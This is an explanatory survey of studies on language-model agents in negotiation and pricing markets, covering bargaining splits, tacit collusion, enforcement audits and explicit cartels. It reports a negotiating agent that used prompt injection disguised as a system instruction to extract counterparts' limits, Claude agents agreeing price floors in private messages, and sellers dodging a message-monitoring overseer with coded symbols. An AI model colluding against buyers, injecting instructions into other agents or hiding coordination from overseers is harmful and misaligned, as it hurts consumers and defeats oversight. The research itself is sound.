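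They also built a Bayesian agent, a program that assigns a probability to every set of values the others might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, and after each response it rules out the values that don't fit. Suppose it values blue chips at $0.90 each and wants five of them. If it offers eight green chips, it gains $0.50, and at least one of the others will accept about 95 per cent of the time, for an expected gain of $0.48. If it offers only four, it gains $2.50, and the chance that anyone accepts falls to 5/9, but the expected gain rises to $1.39. The agent therefore does better with the lower offer, even though it will often be refused. If both of the others refuse it, the agent can also infer that they each value blue chips at more than $0.40.

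Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the highest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent and language models could reach 62 per cent. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and Gemini did worse.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People proposed trades that looked fair but were refused more often. GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that left a good part of the gain to the others, who usually accepted. A group that agrees easily can still leave much of the surplus unclaimed, perhaps because each modest trade uses one of only nine turns.

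Each group contained only one type of agent, so the Bayesian agents' higher gains did not come at the expense of the language models. A Bayesian agent assumes that others accept any trade that benefits them, which seems to describe GPT-4o well, so it might do well in a mixed group, but Qian and colleagues did not test one. They also tried two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades.

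### Different developers, different splits

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that models from different companies bargain differently. Since the companies draw on much the same human text, this suggests that training on it does not fully explain how models bargain. The study ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into three tiers of capability. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The prompts gave the payoff formulas, the probabilities and the discount factors, but no advice on what to offer.

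The game's theoretical benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other, and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. In this equilibrium the parties agree after 1.25 rounds on average, while the language models took 2.98. The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and obtained 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before any discounting for delay. With discounting, they lost a further 21 to 34 per cent of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first. Liang and Xu treat discounting as a stress test, not as an estimate of the actual losses from delay.

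The split of the surplus varied much more than the rate of agreement. When both sides ran on the same model, the buyer received the following percentages of the surplus:

| Developer | Average buyer's share | Range across the three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40 | 38–42 |
| Google | 50 | 44–54 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 70 | 53–91 |

Both sides were copies of the same model, so a gap in general ability between them cannot explain these differences. The overall average of 53.5 per cent, which is close to an even split, combines one family that favours sellers with another that strongly favours buyers. The ranking of the three companies stayed the same when Liang and Xu removed discounting and when they limited the agents to numerical offers. The companies' models learn from overlapping human text, so the differences more likely come from the companies' choices of data or their later training.

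A model's developer is only a rough guide to its bargaining habits, though. The three Qwen tiers differed more from each other than the average Qwen model did from the average OpenAI model. The habits also depend partly on how a model talks. When models could send only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini, while results for the middle and top Gemini models shifted towards sellers.

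The prompt affected the outcome more than any habit of the models did. Among the variables that Liang and Xu changed systematically, the discount factors in the prompt accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares. The models' capability, the buyer's private information and the choice of first proposer accounted for the rest. The models thus responded strongly to the stated terms of the game, as Rubinstein's theory would suggest. But in Rubinstein's model a player's patience is fixed, whereas a firm can choose how patient to make its agent, whatever delay actually costs the firm. The most profitable patience setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

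### Warm and ruthless negotiators

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a 2025 competition in which MIT researchers gave one model many prompts, rather than giving many models one prompt. About 280 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other in more than 180,000 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

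Some negotiations concerned only a price. Others, such as one between a landlord and a tenant, covered several issues, so the parties could trade concessions. The organisers scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the total value the two sides created, the number of messages, and the agent's impression on its counterpart, measured by a questionnaire about fairness, trust and satisfaction.

The researchers measured warmth and dominance separately, so an agent could score high on both, and used regressions to relate each to the results. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents did better on every main measure, including reaching deals and claiming value. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, but they tended to have longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal.

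The scoring helps explain how warmth can increase the value an agent claims. In the negotiations with several issues, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, but only 500 if the talks failed. A ruthless agent that earned 2,600 points per deal but reached a deal only half the time would average 1,550 points per negotiation. A warmer agent that earned only 2,000 per deal but reached a deal 95 per cent of the time would average 1,925.

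One entry, "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. Another, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It was good at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it.

GPT-4o-mini was on both sides of every negotiation, so the results show only which approaches work on that model. It apparently responds to courtesy and hostility much as the people in its training text do. Participants' instructions could also have told agents when to walk away, so the model's own habits may explain only part of how agents reacted. The competition didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. It covered only single encounters, so it doesn't show whether warmth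 would keep helping with a partner that remembers earlier deals.

### A common starting point

These habits can spare agents the work of finding a norm. Two copies of a model that both expect an even split get the whole surplus between them in their first game. The high rates of agreement in most of these studies are consistent with this, as is the success of warm agents with each other.

The benefit depends on both sides having compatible habits. Suppose an OpenAI seller and a Qwen buyer each ask once for the average share of the surplus that their own model family gets in that role in self-play. The seller asks for 60 per cent and the buyer for 70, so the deal fails. With the roles reversed, the Qwen seller asks for 30 per cent and the OpenAI buyer for 40, which leaves 30 per cent unclaimed. Opposed standards of fairness also cause failed deals and unclaimed surplus.

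Real negotiations are more forgiving than a single demand because the agents can make further offers. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' strongest models with one another, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. Gemini took 67 per cent as a buyer and kept 48 per cent as a seller. Qwen kept 27 per cent as a seller, close to the 30 per cent that Qwen sellers averaged in self-play. Qwen sellers seem to bring their habit of accepting low shares into dealings with other models. Incompatible habits therefore did more to give one side a better deal than to make deals fail.

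### A pattern that others can use

An agent can be predictable without being exploitable. If an agent always demands 5 in the demand game, the best reply is to demand 5, and knowing its habit brings no further advantage. An agent that demands 3 after meeting a few demands of 7 is exploitable, because a partner can teach it to give way. Exploitability depends on how the agent responds to pressure rather than how it opens. Likewise, in the ultimatum game, a well-informed proposer will offer only the least the responder will accept, whether that is 30 per cent or 10. The finding in Teo's review that models refuse fewer unfair offers is therefore more worrying than the finding that they make generous ones.

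Other players can learn such patterns. In one experiment that Teo lists, people chose lower numbers in the beauty contest when they knew their opponents were language models, presumably because they expected the models to reason further. The newly trained agent that exploited gpt-oss-120b in the coins game is another example.

In the clearest case from the MIT competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" exploited other agents' tendency to follow text that looks like a system instruction, a habit that people don't have. It sent its counterpart a message in that form, which asked for three offers, from the opening one to the final one, and said that Inject+Voss would not see them. Counterparts that complied revealed how far they would concede. This is *prompt injection*, the use of text in a conversation to pass off one's own instructions as those of the agent's operator. The agent was among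 the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left on counterparts. In single encounters, that impression only lowered its score in the overall ranking, but partners who remembered it might refuse to deal with the agent again.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament that pitted language models against specialised software in a simulated freight market. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once, for up to 12 turns, and no agent could take back a concession. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, given that shippers preferred the cheapest deal they had reached and carriers the best-paid one. An agent that agreed on a good price could still end up without a partner.

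The researchers built nine kinds of negotiating program. The simplest started close to its target and conceded in ever smaller steps. Others searched ahead, calculated the offer with the highest expected value, imitated a stronger program, or learned by reinforcement. The researchers then added nine language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, to the same market. Of the two strongest programs, one calculated its offers and the other had learned by imitation. The language models did significantly worse than these two programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and better in none.

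None of the programs adapted during the tournament, so these losses do not show that anyone had learned the models' habits. Some losses had nothing to do with bargaining. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found a partner only 2.5 per cent of the time because, on the researchers' single-processor workstation, it took longer than the 90-second limit to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of the nine, earned more profit than any other participant on the shippers' side, though the difference was not statistically significant.

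Specialised programs also have fixed habits, which can work badly when the market changes. One reinforcement learner, trained only in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, its rate of finding a partner fell from 62 to 16 per cent. A carrier that concedes easily might do better in such a market, since shippers prefer the cheapest deal. Whether conceding easily is a weakness therefore depends partly on how many rivals an agent has.

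### What changes in stronger models

Stronger models make fewer outright mistakes. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2 per cent of the time, the middle tier 0.6 per cent, and the top tier never. The top tier also obtained 98.9 per cent of the possible surplus before discounting, compared with 91.0 per cent for the weakest, but took 3.25 rounds to agree, compared with 2.75. The top-tier models rejected and revised more offers instead of settling for an early one, so the early concession that Qian and colleagues saw in GPT-4o may be fading.

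An agent can close every deal by conceding everything, so a high rate of agreement does not show whether the tendency to concede is fading. TERMS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, therefore multiplies the share of feasible deals an agent closes by the share of the surplus it gets in those deals. An agent that closes every feasible deal and gets 40 per cent of the surplus scores 0.40, while one that closes 80 per cent of them and gets 60 per cent scores 0.48. The benchmark also includes negotiations in which no price suits both sides, so agreeing is a mistake.

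TERMS-Bench can also help separate habit from ignorance. Zhang and colleagues run the same negotiation three times: with the agent guessing the counterpart's hidden limit and urgency, with the correct probabilities in its prompt, and with the true values. If an agent knows the seller's lowest price and still pays well above it, the problem is how it acts rather than what it knows. Leading models differed in the surplus they won, how well they used the counterpart's cues, and how accurate their beliefs were.

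More capable models do not reliably get a larger share either. Capability helped slightly among OpenAI's models. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent. Stronger agents also got better prices in Project Deal, a trial that Anthropic ran with its employees' belongings. But Qwen's top model, which Liang and Xu describe as highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' models.

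## When high prices without an agreement amount to collusion

Suppose two competing sellers leave their pricing to agents that run on the same language model. If the model tends to add a large markup, buyers will pay high prices from the first day, before either agent has reacted to the other. Prices could instead be just as high because each agent would punish the other for undercutting. Economists use the term *tacit collusion* only for the second case, where high prices depend on the threat of punishment and the rivals have no agreement. The price records may look the same in both cases.

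### The pricing game

Most experiments on this question use a simulated market that follows *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. In every round both set a price at the same time, and 100 potential buyers each choose one of the products or buy nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

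q₁ = 100 · w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) and w₂ = exp((2 − p₂)/0.25)

The 2 stands for the quality of each product, the 0.25 for how different the products seem to buyers, and the 1 in the denominator for the option of buying nothing. A firm that lowers its price gains buyers, some of them from its rival, but never gets every buyer.

A firm that cares only about the current round maximises its profit by charging 0.25/(1 − s) above cost, where s is the share of potential buyers it sells to. If both firms follow this rule, each charges 1.47, sells to 47 per cent of potential buyers and earns 22.3. The competitive price is therefore 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 for each product and earn 33.8 per firm. The *price index* for a price p is (p − 1.47)/(1.92 − 1.47), which is 0 at the competitive price and 1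 at the monopoly price. A profit index is defined the same way, with profits in place of prices.

Two separate firms each have a reason to undercut the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to 1.66, its profit rises to 41.2 for that round and its rival's falls to about 20. By the earlier formula for trigger strategies, a threat to charge the competitive price forever afterwards deters this cut if the discount factor is at least 7.4/18.9, or about 0.39. Even fairly impatient firms could therefore sustain the monopoly price if their agents learn to make and heed such threats.

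### Defining collusion by outcome or by enforcement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broad definition from Abada and colleagues, under which algorithmic collusion occurs whenever learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level and no human designed them to. This definition concerns only the outcome, so an observer who knows the competitive price can apply it to price data.

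Calvano and colleagues use a narrower definition, which they take from the economist Joseph Harrington. It requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high. Without such a scheme, they argue, high prices could mean that the firms have failed to maximise their profits. If two agents both misjudge demand and charge 1.80, either could earn more by undercutting the other, and fails to do so only because of its own mistake.

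### Q-learners that answer a price cut

Calvano and colleagues let two tabular Q-learners, described at the start, set prices. For each agent, the situation s was the pair of prices both firms had charged in the previous round, so an agent could base its next price on its rival's last one. Nobody programmed the agents to do this, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers forced one agent to cut its price after training. The other agent cut its price too, and prices then slowly climbed back.

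Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained Q-learners in the same game and measured how they responded to price cuts. The agents reached a price index of 0.73 (a price of about 1.80) and a profit index of 0.86. When one agent cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first agent ended up with less profit than if it had kept its price. These agents therefore colluded under both definitions.

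High prices among simple learners do not always have this cause. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) recounts two other explanations from earlier work. Some learners explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable, and reach high prices even though they remember too little to carry out a threat. Identical learners may also always try the same price at the same time, so neither sees what it would gain by undercutting the other.

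Firms also seem unlikely to use Q-learners like these. With the settings that Tran and Yu took from Calvano and colleagues, an agent still sets at least 1 per cent of its prices at random after a million rounds. Fish and colleagues add that competitors could easily exploit such an agent. They tested language models next because these need no training in the market.

### Language models in the same market

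Each agent in the main experiment was a copy of GPT-4, and each pair played for 300 rounds. An agent's prompt contained its cost, the prices, sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, and the plans the agent had written for itself in the previous round. The prompt did not include the demand formula or the fact that the competitor was also a program. The agents could not send messages.

The researchers compared two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit prompt" also warned against actions that undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged some risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69, an index of about 0.5. With the profit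 prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the profit prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the undercutting prompt did not work by giving agents new information.

The effect also appears in newer models, but its size varies. In a 2026 update, Fish and colleagues gave the profit prompt to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and found an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.2, compared with a profit of 22.3 at the competitive price. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but only about 5 per cent of its runs ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

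Under the outcome definition, the GPT-4 agents colluded. Fish and colleagues examined what the agents wrote and how their prices moved to find out whether the agents also enforced those prices.

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these, 221, were closer in meaning to avoiding a war than to starting one, and about 60 per cent came from agents with the profit prompt. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, roughly a twelfth of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite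 directions.

This experiment shows that an agent's written plans influence its prices, but not that the competitor would have retaliated against a price cut. To look for retaliation, Fish and colleagues used a regression that predicts an agent's price from its own last price and its competitor's. With the profit prompt, if the competitor's last price was lower by 1, the agent's predicted price was lower by 0.10. With the undercutting prompt, it was lower by only 0.02. They interpret this tendency to follow the competitor's price as a sign of reward and punishment.

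But prices would also move together if firms never punished each other. When a rival's price cut takes some of a firm's buyers, the firm's share s falls, and so does the markup that maximises its current profit, 0.25/(1 − s). Tran and Yu calculate that a firm that considered only current profit would lower its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 of the rival's cut, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. The regression coefficient of 0.10 is smaller, although a regression on observed prices does not measure quite the same thing as the response to a single cut. Tran and Yu also told a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to consider only the current round, and the regression still gave a coefficient of 0.21, about twice the figure for the GPT-4 agents.

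A calculated fear of retaliation doesn't easily explain another of Fish and colleagues' results. Impatient agents should care less about a future price war and so charge less. But when the researchers added to the undercutting prompt that earlier profits are better than later ones, the average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. The instruction gave no discount factor, so the agents may not have known how impatient to be.

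### High prices without threats

Calvano and colleagues assume in their definition that high prices come either from punishment or from a failure to maximise profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues constructed a case where prices are high without either.

Their market is simpler. Production costs nothing, the cheaper of two sellers gets every buyer, and buyers will pay any price up to 1. Competition should therefore drive the price almost to zero. One seller, the *learner*, uses a *no-regret* algorithm. Its average profit falls short of what the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices by at most a gap that shrinks towards zero over time. Many standard learning methods have this property, and some researchers have proposed a stricter version as a mark of fair competition. The other seller, the *optimiser*, chooses its pricing policy after the learner commits to its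 algorithm.

Suppose the optimiser picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every round and ignores everything the learner does. If the learner charges p, it is the cheaper seller with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the learner settles there and earns 1/4. The optimiser then sells only when its price is below 1/2. That happens half the time, at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8. Buyers pay 3/8 on average, in a market where two competing sellers should charge close to zero.

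The optimiser can do better with another random policy, in which the chance that its price exceeds x is c/x for every x between c and 1. The learner then earns x · c/x = c at any price in that range. A tiny adjustment can make the top of the range slightly more profitable for the learner, which then charges almost 1. The optimiser usually charges less and earns c · ln(1/c). This is greatest at c = 1/e, where each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found the same value numerically. For every no-regret learner, they prove the much weaker result that the average price stays above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however small the price steps and hence the competitive price.

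If the learner uses the stricter kind of algorithm, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other pricing algorithm. The optimiser's prices never respond to anything, so they cannot contain a threat. Yet when both sellers use the stricter kind, prices fall to the competitive level. The same algorithm can therefore lead to competition or to high prices, depending on the algorithm it faces.

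The learner arguably does deter undercutting. If the optimiser charged 0.97 in every round, the learner would eventually find that 0.96 earns more and take all the buyers. The optimiser keeps its prices random and often high partly because the learner would adapt to anything simpler. But this adaptation is ordinary learning, and a rule against it would be hard to write without also covering algorithms that compete. A single price cut would also provoke almost no reaction, because one round hardly changes a long history. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats.

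### Forcing a cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu still require enforcement, and they test for it directly. Their audit copies a running market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, it makes one agent cut its price for one round, either by 10 per cent or to the level that maximises its profit in that round. Both versions then continue for several rounds. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the audit gives both versions the same random seeds. Any later difference between them should come from the cut.

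Suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the original, and one is forced to charge 1.63 in the copy. A rival that matches the cut will charge 1.81 in the original and 1.63 in the copy, so its response is 1 per unit of the cut. To count as punishment, a response must be larger than that of a firm that maximises only its current profit, and the cut must not raise the profit of the firm that made it. The rule behind the response does not matter, so an agent that simply copies its rival's last price can count as an enforcer.

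The audit also tests agents that cannot collude, for example because their instructions or training make only the current round count. If these agents reach high prices too, the prices do not prove collusion. To check that the audit can detect punishment, it is also run on agents known to punish price cuts. Copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer a cut by charging the competitive price for a round, responded with 1.72 per unit, and the audit detected this.

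Tran and Yu also multiply all money amounts by ten. This doesn't change the economics, so agents at an equilibrium should keep the same price index, whereas the index would change for an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost. Without special instructions, Qwen3-8B's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 after the change, which suggests that it was anchoring on the numbers in its prompt.

Two copies without a forced price cut agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls when the models ran on the researchers' own machines, but in only 23 to 45 per cent with OpenAI's hosted models, so the estimates for the hosted models are less precise. The audit can also miss an agent that punishes only repeated cuts.

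### What training against different rivals teaches

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to set prices against either copies of itself or a programmed rival, for 16 rounds at a time. For the audit, they paired the trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one training run of each kind, with a Q-learner and GPT-5.2 for comparison. Responses are per unit of the price cut, and the last column is for the cut that maximises profit in the round when it happens.

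| Agent, paired with itself | Price index | Profit index | Rival's response | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 13.12 | −1.69 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained in self-play | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | No clear effect |
| Trained against tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

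The untrained model charged so much that it sold very little. Self-play brought its price down to about the competitive level, but it did so by teaching the model a fixed habit of charging 1.50, or cost plus 0.50. The model ignored its rival and kept the 0.50 markup after the currency changed, even though the competitive markup was then 4.73.

An agent that cut its price against the tit-for-tat rival gained for only one round, so it learned to keep its price high. But this rival never cut first, so the agent had no chance to learn how to respond to a cut. When two copies of this agent met, both charged 2.00, twice their cost, as if a cut would be punished, yet neither responded when the other cut its price by 10 per cent. The cut raised profit by 39 per cent of what a firm earns in a round at the competitive price. The same happened in all three training runs.

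The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the rounds. The agent could stop the cuts for ten rounds by starting a price war, which required charging at least 0.1 less than both the competitive price and the rival's reduced price, but it learned to match the cuts instead. A pair of these agents also charged 2.00 and had the same profit index of 0.96, but each matched a 10 per cent cut in full, and in the run shown the cut lost money. Since both kinds of pair charged 2.00 in nearly every round, nobody could have distinguished them by analysing their ordinary prices.

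This enforcement was weak. Of nine training runs against the cheater, two ended with prices at or below cost and seven produced pairs that kept prices high. A 10 per cent price cut lost money in only four of those seven. With so few runs, the 95 per cent interval for the share of runs that produce enforcement is wide, from 14 to 79 per cent. Among three slightly larger or different models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, three of nine pairs enforced high prices.

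Matching deters so little because the agents' price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price. Under the demand formula, if one agent cuts its price by 5 per cent and the other matches it, both charge 1.90 and each earns 33.7 instead of 33.3. Small cuts therefore pay even when the rival follows. If the cut is 20 per cent, both end up charging 1.60 and each earns only 27.2. A 10 per cent cut is close to the borderline. The agent that cuts first gains 0.395 of a round's competitive profit. If the agents then keep copying each other's last price, it loses 0.434 in the next round and gains 0.395 again in the one after. The cut fails to pay only if the discount factor is above 0.395/0.434, or 0.91.

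During training, answering every cheat with a price war would have earned the agent about 5 per cent more than matching, even after the cost of the war. But in each run the agent tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 answers to a cheat. The training method compares the results of eight parallel sessions and reinforces whatever did better than their average, so it cannot reinforce an answer that none of them tries. Matching is easier to discover because the agent only has to copy a number that is already in its prompt. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained agents charged 1.34 almost all the time.

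Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training, the agents in all four runs learned to punish the cheater with a price war. In three of the runs, however, they did so mostly in situations like those of the forced wars, and a 10 per cent price cut from 2.00 was profitable. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered this punishment in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about 30 times as much experience.

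We don't know how far these results extend to larger models. Training lasted at most a few hundred steps, and larger models might find strategies that these did not. But untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried the price war no more often than the small ones, which is some evidence against this. The trained agents had also partly learned rules about particular numbers, since two of the seven pairs with high prices stopped charging them when the currency changed.

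### Prompted agents that talk about price wars

Tran and Yu also audited nine language models that set prices from a prompt, without training in the game. Only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, while a firm maximising only its current profit would have matched 37 per cent of it. This response disappeared when the instructions made only the current round count, so it seems to depend on future rounds counting too. The result gives some support to Fish and colleagues' view that language models can enforce high prices.

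Yet enforcement did not reliably bring high profits. Only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices. Its average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, which was not significantly higher. In Fish and colleagues' longer runs, profit was about 1.22 times the competitive level. Two of the other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, charged close to the competitive price. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so we don't know whether the original agents would have punished a price cut.

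The agents' written responses were a poor guide to their actions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and models with public weights did so in up to 16 per cent, but none of those models retaliated.

The audit also covered a simulated asset market, where informed traders can earn more together by trading less aggressively. Q-learners traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, but when one traded more aggressively, it earned more and the others did not react. The learners had stopped trying some aggressive orders because random noise made those orders look unprofitable early on. No language model in this market punished aggressive trading unless instructed to. Both markets are much simpler than real ones. They have only two firms or a few traders, and their demand or pricing rules never change.

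### What enforcement means for buyers

Buyers pay 2.00 whether the agents match price cuts or ignore them. At that price the two firms together sell 67 units, compared with 94 at the competitive price, so some people who would have bought at the lower price go without. The outcome definition captures this harm better than the enforcement definition.

Whether agents punish price cuts matters more for predicting what would bring prices down. If none do, a firm that lets its agent experiment with lower prices will gain, and its rival then has a reason to follow. High prices may still last a long time if every firm uses a fixed agent that never tries a cut. If agents match cuts, a firm that experiments may lose money and go back to the high price, so a regulator would have to change how the agents respond. Neither remedy would work at the equilibrium in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market,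 because neither seller makes a threat that a regulator could forbid, and neither would gain by cutting its price.

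## Cartels that agents agree in words, and break

Sellers that see only each other's prices have to infer what a price means. A rise might be an invitation to follow, a mistake or the result of higher costs. Agents that can exchange messages have less to guess, because one can propose a price and the others can accept it. They then form a *cartel*, a group of rivals that agree to limit competition, for instance by setting a minimum price or dividing up the customers. (Such an agreement also matters for legal liability, which a later section covers.)

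Messages help sellers agree on a price, but they do less to prevent undercutting. A promise does not change what a seller earns by breaking it, and a seller that plans to cheat can make the same promise as one that plans to keep it.

Talk can even make cheating more profitable. Suppose three sellers stock the same bottled water, which costs them $1.50 a bottle, and 90 customers a day each buy a bottle from whoever is cheapest. If its rivals charge $1.60, a seller that charges $1.59 earns $8.10 a day. If it first persuades them to charge $2.15, it can charge $2.14 and earn $57.60. To get them to charge more without messages, it would have to raise its own price first and lose sales until they followed.

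### Price floors by the third round

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game, in which three to eight Claude agents competed as sellers by setting prices. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One wrote that they all had the same costs, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

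In theory, such a floor is harder to keep in a larger group. In the textbook version of the game, the cheapest seller gets every buyer, and sellers tied at the lowest price share the buyers equally. If all n sellers keep to the floor, each earns 1/n of the joint profit. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of it for one round, but the price war that follows leaves every seller with no profit. The threat of a price war therefore deters cheating only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Anthropic did not publish price levels or the number of runs, so we cannot tell from its results how far the floors raised prices or whether larger groups found them harder to keep.

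Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents could still see everyone's prices on a public board, and they matched each other to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers of the same product also charge the same price when they compete fiercely, but that price is close to cost. Copies of one model may also choose the same price without reacting to each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. A forced price cut, as in Tran and Yu's audit, would show whether the agents were punishing undercutting, and the price level would show whether buyers were paying more.

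Being alike does not always help agents cooperate. When Anthropic had agents that could talk to each other play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Higher prices and fewer sales

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, compared markets with and without messages and published the prices. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each round, every seller could name an asking price, every buyer could name a bid, and each could trade one lot. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and a matched pair traded at the average of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

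In the basic setting, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it in the next round. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude. To measure coordination, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each seller's private reasoning from 1 (no coordination) to 4 (high coordination). They did not show it the messages, so that the score would reflect what the seller intended rather than what it told the others.

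GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages scored significantly higher on coordination, and their asking prices became more alike over time. The researchers also tested two kinds of outside pressure. In one, sellers learned that an overseer was monitoring their messages for collusion. In the other, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission a seller that did not keep up its profit margins. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the sellers' total profit by their average margin over $80.

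| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of a possible 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages and both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

With messages, the average price was $2.81 higher, but the sellers earned less in total, apparently because they sold much less. The buyers were bargaining too and could refuse to pay more. Each condition had only ten sessions, and the 95 per cent intervals for both prices and profits overlap, so the experiment is better evidence that messages encourage sellers to coordinate than that messages raise prices.

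The benchmark is also open to question. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything above it as a sign of collusion. But with five sellers, five buyers and one lot each, everyone can trade at any single price from $80 to $100. A price of $90 splits the surplus evenly, and a higher price may only mean that the sellers bargained harder.

The overseer, another language model, also scored the sellers' messages from 1 to 4. After a score of 4, sellers could send at most five characters per message. Some kept communicating with single symbols, such as a downward arrow that could be read as a call to lower asking prices. One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Prices still fell, and asking prices became less alike. But when the prompt also included the chief executive's threat, the overseer made almost no difference to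 the price.

### Vending machines on the same street

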